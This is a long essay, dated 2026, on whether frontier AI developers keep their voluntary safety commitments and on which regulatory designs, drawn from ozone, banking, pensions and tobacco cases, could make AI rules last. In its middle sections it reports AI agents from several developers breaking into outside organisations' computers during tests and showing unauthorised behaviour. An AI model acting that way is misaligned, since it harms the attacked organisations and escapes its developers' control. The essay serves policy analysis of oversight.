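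The rule about AI that builds AI has changed the most. Until February 2026, it required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks once a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model could not yet do this, but said the possibility was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a new one, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in what models can do, not in how much researchers get done. In July, it added that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

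Then METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. She may be wrong, since METR used a different baseline period and its estimate is uncertain. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

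Crossing this threshold activates the promises to delay and can require an outside review. Anthropic had a sensible reason for the July change, since steady progress is weaker evidence that AI is about to speed up its own development out of control. But the company writes the threshold, revises it as its models approach it, and decides whether they have crossed it. It could therefore keep every promise in the policy without the policy ever restricting what it does.

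### What other developers promised

OpenAI added a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

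Clauses that only require a company to stay a little safer than its least careful rival may not keep it very safe, because one careless company can lower the standard for all the others. Suppose five developers each catch 90% of dangerous requests, and then one cuts its effort and catches only 50%. The other four could drop to 55% and still keep their promise to be better, but they would miss 45% of dangerous requests instead of 10%.

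Google said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In the same month it dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, and the executives who explained the change mentioned global competition for leadership in AI. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk, so the promise would not cover a model that adds nothing to what a rival's model already offers. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and delivered it in August.

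Companies have also done badly at keeping promises about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised amount.

### How outsiders scored the promises

In July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release, share information about risks and protect models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%,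 and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero in that area.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its models well without saying how, because the details would help thieves. But outsiders can't credit secret precautions, and the public has little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed the pledge, and 12 had published a framework by the end of 2025. The nonprofit SaferAI scored those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have improved without solving new technical problems. The scores don't measure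 whether companies followed their frameworks.

One of the most common gaps was that companies didn't specify what would make them pause development. Yet in Seoul they had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that promise because it allows the company to go ahead when rivals do.

### Who can make a company keep its word?

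Courts don't usually enforce promises a company makes to the general public, so the company's internal structure matters. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit held about 26% of the shares after the change and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

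Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. This allows them to give up profit for safety but seldom forces them to. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so being harmed by an AI model doesn't give someone the right to sue under this law. Even when shareholders sue, courts accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal stake in it.

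OpenAI is under tighter limits than that, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before allowing the change. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making powerful AI benefit humanity, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release.

Legal control may still fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. In practice, the employees and Microsoft had more power over the company than the board did.

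OpenAI has also rewritten its principles. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help that project instead. Altman doesn't repeat this promise in *Our principles* (2026). He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but doesn't specify when. He also promises to be open about when and why the principles change. According to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the emphasis has moved from long-term risks towards prosperity and the spread of power. Outsiders don't seem to be able to enforce any of these principles.

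Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of people with no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. In 2023, Anthropic described its safety policy as a formal directive of the board, which is ultimately accountable to the trust. The board has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, but the trust can't veto them. The trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, and it could eventually replace directors who ignored its advice. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

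Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The listing brings in shareholders who expect growth, but it also makes some promises easier to enforce. In a listed company, a shareholder with $2 million in shares can sue over the balance between profit and public purpose. Investors can also sue if a company misleads them about its precautions, but neither kind of lawsuit would stop Anthropic from openly weakening its policy.

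State law has begun to turn voluntary policies into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but developers write those frameworks themselves and can amend them. To comply with such laws, Anthropic has published a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California cannot necessarily enforce the promises in that policy.

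### Costly steps that nobody had required

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Developers then took several expensive steps. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to concentrate on safety. Later that month, it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

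Anthropic announced three separate delays on 30 November, which some news reports treated as one. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

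Some of these steps used resources that could have made Anthropic's models more capable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. It also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

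Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. This could make Anthropic's promises easier to check, depending on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions had made METR's autumn assessment harder for others to check. But METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, so readers at least know that some material was removed.

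The smallest of the new steps is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. The wait does not cover safety work, and The Straits Times notes that it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Amodei calls his voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models remain before nobody can stop AI from taking control. Six waits would give humanity 84 days. He calls this estimate optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits.

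A more realistic calculation gives a much shorter delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model takes 120 days to develop, and using the latest model makes researchers 20% faster than using the one before. In 14 days with the older model, they fall behind by 2.8 days of work. Making that up with the newer one takes about 2.3 days, which is how much the wait delays the next model. Over six generations, the delay adds up to about two weeks. A 90-day wait would delay each model by 15 days. These figures are invented, and the delay would grow if each new model sped up research more, but a wait of this kind delays a developer by far less than its own length.

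Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Amodei responds to this kind of argument by saying that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Others share Häggström's distrust. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

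Hours after Amodei's essay came out, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before crossing each agreed threshold. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures, although they are commercially sensitive.

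Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's essay doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. The essay therefore commits OpenAI to very little. Its strongest point comes from OpenAI's own experience. The company says that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that a developer that slows down alone can't know whether the others are doing the same.

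### Why some promises lasted

Cost partly explains which promises companies have kept. They have mostly kept promises to publish documents and appoint officers, while promises that would have required large amounts of computing power or stopped them from training have often disappeared. But the delays and pauses of late 2026 were expensive, and no existing promise clearly required them. Before 2026, Anthropic had a pledge to pause but never used it. It dropped the pledge in February 2026 and then delayed a model that November.

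Public incidents fit the timing better. Developers loosened several promises in 2025 and early 2026, when the danger was mostly theoretical, and took their costliest precautions after their agents had attacked real organisations. They also faced other pressures at about the same time, including the November elections and the preparations for Anthropic's share sale, so the incidents may be only part of the cause. The precautions may also have cost less than companies feared. Anthropic's shares rose by 7 to 8% on the morning it announced its delay, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

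Rivals' actions affected Anthropic's decisions both before and after the incidents. Anthropic gave up its pledge because it feared having to stop alone. By the time it postponed its next model, OpenAI had already paused training and shelved a release, so Anthropic risked falling less far behind. Restraint would therefore be more stable among several companies than at one, but a single large developer returning to full speed could end it.

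Outside observers affect both what companies do and what they admit. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Anthropic reported its models' attacks after its own review of 141,000 test runs, but OpenAI's case was already public by then.

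The next test will come in January 2027. Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The company hasn't committed to a public standard for that decision, and no outsider can order it to wait.

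## What has made rules last, and which of those designs could work for AI?

Amodei wants Congress to give a government agency the power that no outsider has now, which is to make a frontier developer wait. His November essay proposes five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in detail:

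1. Developers assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when their own staff start using it, as well as before they sell it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model.
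3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones, and the agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The agency decides which safety measures a model must have at each level of ability, and blocks models that lack them.

Such a law would have to stay effective through changes of government, heavy lobbying and rapid changes in the technology. Some older rules have done so, for several reasons.

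### Planned updating

CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs from the 1986 level, which scientists soon found was far too little. In 1990 the member countries agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The world has now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying gases that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

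A change to a treaty normally binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The *Montreal Protocol* has a faster procedure for gases it already covers. Scientists report first, proposals go out at least six months before a meeting, and the countries try to reach a consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can decide. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, requires this majority to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, normally six months after official notice, according to a clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

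Some of these changes are very small. In 1995, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the countries changed 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that limits HCFCs, the gases that first replaced CFCs. They could do this without renegotiating the treaty.

Amodei's fifth principle would work in a similar way. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that he prefers ability thresholds set by an agency over caps on computing power. A computing threshold written into a statute goes out of date as algorithms improve and can become too broad, and only a new vote can change it. Hot Air reports a critic's claim that a draft law Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, when today's frontier models use about 10^27.

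The agency's power to lengthen the wait in the fourth principle may matter more than the starting figure. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI could improve itself. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Nobody has tested the model against a real case, but its results suggest that a law fixed at 60 days would gain much less time than that.

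Ozone was an easier problem than AI. Officials could count tonnes of gas, and the largest chemical companies came to support the ban because they had substitutes to sell. There is no equally good way to measure how dangerous a model is. Westover and Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators can't reliably predict what a model might do, so approving models one by one could give dangerous work "a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

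This objection has most force if passing a test is enough to get approval. An agency could instead treat a failed test as a reason to stop and a passed test as only one piece of evidence, and make the developer prove that its precautions work. It could also use computing power to decide which developers to look at, since a crude measure works well for that purpose. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal that Hadfield and two colleagues made in 2023 for a national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data they trained it on and what they know about its dangers, but they would not have to meet any standard. The first threshold would have been just above GPT-4, then the largest model, and the three expected it to move as the government learned more. Setting the threshold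 somewhat wrong does little damage if developers who cross it only have to file a report.

### Examiners on site

Amodei models the embedded evaluators on bank supervision. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks all year. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and can demand changes before depositors lose money, whereas a court usually gets involved after the damage is done.

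Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, tested whether closer supervision helps. Each regional branch of the Federal Reserve watches the largest banks in its district most closely, so a medium-sized bank gets more attention in a district without very large banks. The closely watched banks made safer loans and had steadier results than similar banks elsewhere, and didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

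Examiners can also find problems and fail to get them fixed. Between 2004 and 2008, examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual, according to a Senate investigation, but the agency did not force the bank to correct them. The bank, which had about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Washington Mutual's fees had supplied 12 to 15% of the agency's revenue, and the bank could have moved to a different regulator by changing its charter. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks.

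Since 1991, Congress has required bank regulators to impose stricter limits on a bank as its capital shrinks, and normally to close it within 90 days once its capital falls below 2% of its assets. But Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised just before it failed, because the official measure left out most of its losses on bonds. An automatic trigger for AI would fail in the same way if it relied on a test that dangerous models could pass.

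According to The Indian Express, embedded evaluators would check whether a developer follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei would give the government the power to stop a training run based on what the evaluators found. Given what happened at Washington Mutual, it would be wise for the law to list findings that require the agency to act or explain publicly, within a few weeks, why it has not.

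thezvi writes that AI developers have voluntarily let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets. A bank can't keep examiners out for this reason, because the law gives them access and makes it a crime for them to leak what they learn. A similar law for AI evaluators would remove the developers' best excuse for limiting access.

Hot Air's main complaint is that the evaluators are not independent, because the groups able to do the work share funders, friends and history with Anthropic. The article mixes this with gossip about people's private lives, but the field really is small. Bank supervision suggests a partial remedy. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) studied banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn. The federal examiners lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as the state examiners, though both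 apply the same rules. If two separate groups took turns evaluating each AI developer, a lenient group would be easier to spot.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the state examiners' leniency was related to how much weight they gave to the local economy. They found no sign that the examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. A federal agency could similarly go easy on American AI developers because it worries about the country's lead over China, even if none of its staff wants to work for those developers.

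### Groups with a stake in the rule

Social Security, the American public pension, began in 1935 and now pays about 70 million people. President Roosevelt insisted on funding it with a tax on wages, so that workers would feel they had earned their pensions and no later politician could abolish them. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a sharp cut for people who retire early, and within days the Senate rejected the idea by 96 votes to 0. In 2005 President Bush campaigned for months to move part of the programme into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the plan.

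The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans so politically active. It gave them enough money to retire, time to take part in politics and a good reason to watch Congress.

Pensioners don't have a firm legal right to the money. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that Congress may change or reduce the benefits, and in 1983, when the programme was close to running short, Congress did so by gradually raising the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. But the payments continue if Congress does nothing, so anyone who wants to cut them has to win a vote. The programme's reserves are due to run out in the early 2030s. Benefits would then fall by about a fifth unless Congress acted, so pensioners would need to win a vote to prevent the cut.

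An AI safety rule has no natural defenders of this kind, because the people it saves never find out. But lawmakers could create some. Licensed evaluators would lose their income if Congress repealed the rule. A developer that had paid for expensive precautions would want its rivals to pay for them too, as the chemical companies did with ozone. Hospitals, banks and power companies would want protection from AI-assisted attacks, particularly if the law entitled them to early warning of dangerous models.

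These groups would not be equally useful. People who earn money from a rule will defend it whether or not it works. American tax-preparation companies, for example, have lobbied for years against letting people file their taxes directly with the government for free. Evaluators could defend tests that everyone passes. Developers may also want less regulation than their leaders call for in public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but objects, according to Common Dreams, that Anthropic's lobbyists have so far promoted only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

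Hospitals and banks are probably the best defenders of AI rules, because they are harmed when a rule doesn't work as well as when it ends. They are rich and well organised, and politicians in every district listen to them. But they would fight hardest for the parts of the law that protect their own computers, so somebody else would have to defend the rules meant to prevent biological weapons or the loss of control of AI.

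### Shared ownership

Citizens who own part of an industry gain from its growth and keep some influence over it. Norway and Alaska both put oil money into public funds, but only Norway has kept to its original spending plan.

Norway's oil fund received its first money in 1996 and was worth about $2 trillion by late 2025, or some $350,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that, over time, they spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. They first estimated this return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The money goes into the general budget, which pays for services such as hospitals and schools. The rule is a political agreement, not a statute, so a simple majority in parliament could ignore it. The government spent more than 3% of the fund in 2020, during the pandemic, and later returned to spending less than 3%.

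Alaska's voters wrote the state's oil fund into its constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals must go into the fund, and politicians may spend the earnings but not the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident a yearly dividend, which reached $2,072 in 2015. Then oil prices collapsed, and the state, which has no income tax or state sales tax, faced a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022. Some legislators sued because a statute already set the formula for the payment. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend still needs the legislature's approval each year, like any other spending.

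The dividend was $1,000 in 2025, but the old formula would have given roughly $3,800. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, which bought more than three times as much then as it did in 2025.

Hundreds of thousands of Alaskans received the dividend and noticed every cut, but they couldn't save it. Like American pensioners, they had no firm legal right to the money. But they get no dividend unless the legislature acts, and the dividend competes with schools and roads for money in a state where hardly anyone wants a new tax. The constitution protected the fund's principal, which has survived. Norway's spending rule has weaker legal protection but has been easier to keep, because Norwegians also pay high taxes and their fund has grown so fast that 3% of it is a larger sum nearly every year. Nobody knows how well the rule would survive a long fall in the fund's value.

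Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing the income from AI by how much control each gives citizens over the machines and companies that produce it:

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from rich owners | Nothing |
| Basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| State fund | The same, and the state also votes as a shareholder |
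| Personal capital, where each citizen owns shares | Their own shares, votes and dividends |
| Personal capital with "kill switches" | Also a device that can shut down some machines |

A basic income stops if the state stops paying or can no longer tax the companies. A state fund still receives its dividends wherever a company moves. If citizens own capital themselves, the dividends don't have to pass through the government. Trammell and Ho include kill switches, which would let citizens turn off machines, mainly to show how far the idea could go. The switches would give citizens something like the power that workers have when they strike. But criminals or frightened owners could also turn off a power station, and Trammell and Ho warn of immense risks.

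Growiec and colleagues expect capital taxes and shares for every citizen to work longest. They also point out that in a country that is behind in AI, domestic inequality is the same whether the profits from AI go to foreigners or to the AI systems themselves. Such a country can't easily tax an American developer's profits, but it can buy shares in the developer, much as Norway buys shares in foreign companies.

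Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares. People might save too little, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach. Handing out shares wouldn't solve the first problem if people could sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, and many people sold theirs for very little. The law could forbid sales, but the United States did that with Native Americans' plots of land and then let officials lift the restriction.

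State funds have a different weakness, which is that rulers control the money. Governments have held oil money the same way, and it has helped dictators stay in power. Personal capital is therefore the better choice in a country with weak institutions, at least if its courts will protect small shareholders. A country with strong institutions, like Norway, can do well with a state fund. In both cases, Alaska's experience suggests that payments should be automatic unless legislators vote to stop them.

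### More than one enforcer

For four decades American smokers lost nearly every lawsuit against cigarette companies, and federal health regulators had almost no power over cigarettes. In 1994 Mississippi sued the companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and other states followed. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on advertising. The other four had already settled for about $40 billion. The industry, which had been able to hold off Congress, could not also hold off every state's attorney general.

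A rule is more likely to be enforced if several bodies can enforce it. If each has a 40% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that three all fail is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Real enforcers aren't independent, because the same lobbyists and fear of China affect all of them, so the real chance is higher. A federal law that bars states from acting would also remove many enforcers at once.

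Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. According to thezvi, he also wants companies to stay liable for carelessness even if they have obeyed every AI law. Hyperdimensional's October 2025 proposal, *Be It Enacted*, would have stopped states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years. It would have required developers to disclose their safety practices and still let injured people sue under ordinary law.

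The argument for such a ban is that 50 different sets of rules are expensive to follow, and that the strictest large state ends up deciding for people who can't vote there. This complaint is fair when rules bind thousands of small businesses, but much weaker when they bind a handful of frontier developers that could send the same risk report to every state. A minimum can also include a common form for these reports while still letting states ask for more.

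Lawsuits can also fail, because negligence law generally holds people responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen what its AI agent did. One of the papers collected with LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* replies that AI systems are hard to predict partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can understand. It therefore proposes that courts relax the foreseeability requirement for victims. Hadfield's register would make companies that buy AI services help enforce the rules, because they would face penalties for using an unregistered model. The government could then take a dangerous model out of commercial use by suspending its registration.

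AI systems could also enforce the law by refusing to break it. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "law-following AI" for agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal methods. Such agents would be most valuable inside governments. Soldiers and officials now restrain a president because they have their own values and fear prosecution, and they sometimes resign. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. The next official carried out the order, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon left office within ten months. An obedient AI system would have carried out the order at once, and no resignation would have alerted the public.

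Law-following AI can't stop a government from exploiting gaps in the law, and LawAI admits that clever systems will be good at finding them. It also wouldn't help people harmed by the law itself. For example, a clerk who followed the law would still have processed most of the Native American land losses.

LawAI therefore proposes a second check. Congress would ban the government from using most AI systems in a few dangerous areas, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use one there, the president would have to describe the system, its safeguards and its permitted users, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. If Congress deadlocked, as it often does, the ban would stay in place. The drawback is that the government might also go without useful systems, including ones that would catch more criminals.

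*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers a more general plan for spreading power over AI. It treats some AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, beside people, states and companies, and proposes that federal, state and other bodies check one another as the branches of a government do. The plan assumes a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, and it would be of little use where one party controls the courts.

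### Who restrains the regulator?

Several of these proposals give a single agency great power over the world's most valuable companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers to write the rules and keep smaller ones out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, calls a plan of this kind a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting long delays, victory for China and "pure regulatory capture".

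The worry about abuse has some basis. In 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain during a dispute with the company, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the decision. An agency that could stop any training run would have much more power, which a president could use to punish a company that had criticised him or to help one that had paid for his campaign. Amodei argues that the agency should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that it can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. The Anthropic case suggests that such limits can work when judges are independent and act quickly.

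A good approval process would include written reasons, a deadline and a fast appeal to a court. The deadline would also partly answer Sacks's complaint about queues. Lawmakers must still decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the model can then be released, a president can disable the law by cutting the agency's staff. If the model stays blocked, the same cuts would stop the whole industry, and its powerful companies would lobby for a bigger agency. But blocking by default could delay a harmless model for months, so it suits only the few models that exceed a threshold for serious danger.

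Capture is harder to prevent, because the agency will depend on developers for knowledge as well as for access. Hadfield suggests recruiting private companies to develop better ways of regulating AI and sell them as a service. These companies could attract experts whom a government can't afford. But the government would have to assign them to developers and charge every developer a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise the companies might compete for business by being lenient, as Chile's exhaust-testing stations did.

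Some critics think no regulator could do this job. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks Amodei's plan would let AI progress become dramatically faster than it is now. A ban leaves officials fewer judgments to make, so companies have fewer chances to influence them. But somebody still has to decide which models are superintelligent, and developers have more to gain from influencing that one decision.

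### Rigid or easy to change?

A rule that is hard to change can resist pressure but goes out of date, while one that is easy to update is also easy to weaken. Which risk is worse depends on how fast technology changes and how likely each update is to weaken the rule. Suppose nobody can change a rule, and each year new technology puts 30% of the danger it still covers out of its reach. After five years it covers 0.7^5, or 17%, of what it was written for. Now suppose an agency can rewrite the rule every year to restore full coverage, but each review has a 20% chance of leaving it permanently useless. After five years the rule has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of still working.

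If the technology changed slowly and the rigid rule lost only 5% of its coverage a year, it would still cover 77% of the danger after five years and would be much better than the flexible one. In this simple model, a flexible rule is better whenever the yearly chance that a review guts it is smaller than the share of the danger that a rigid rule would stop covering each year. AI changes so fast that flexible rules look better for anything that depends on what models can do. Rules about who may sue, who gets access and who votes don't go out of date in the same way, so legislators can make those as rigid as they like.

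Flexible rules also work better if they are easier to tighten than to loosen. A 1987 American law lets the Department of Energy set stricter efficiency standards for household appliances but forbids it to weaken them. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration required new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient than before. The Bush administration tried to lower this to 20%, but in 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not. If a similar clause in an AI law cut the chance of a ruinous review from 20% to 5% a year, the chance of the rule in the example surviving five years would rise from 33% to 77%.

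A one-way rule, which an agency can tighten but not loosen, also protects mistakes. If the agency set a threshold too low, perhaps after a frightening incident, it could not raise it even if later tests showed that the models were harmless. Congress could still vote to loosen the rule, and that would at least happen in public. A milder version would let the agency loosen a threshold, but only after independent evaluators published evidence and a second body, such as a bipartisan board, agreed. The ozone treaty works somewhat like this, since changing its limits requires majorities of both rich and developing countries.

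One-way rules protect a law's text but not its enforcement. A president who can't raise a threshold can still leave the agency without a director, cut its budget or tell it to stop investigating. Funding the agency automatically through a fee on developers would help protect its budget. The fee that Washington Mutual paid its regulator was dangerous partly because the bank could switch to another regulator and take its money with it. A frontier developer could not do that if the law created only one regulator.

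Legislators can also choose what happens when nobody acts. When a rule becomes outdated, its opponents usually win by waiting. If a registration threshold fell by two-thirds each year unless the agency published reasons to keep it higher, opponents would have to persuade the agency in public. This would be a fairly small burden on developers, who would only have to file a report. An automatically falling threshold would be a poor way to decide which models to block, because it would soon cover many harmless ones. For those decisions, Congress would have to trust an agency's judgment and give courts, states and outside evaluators enough power to challenge it.
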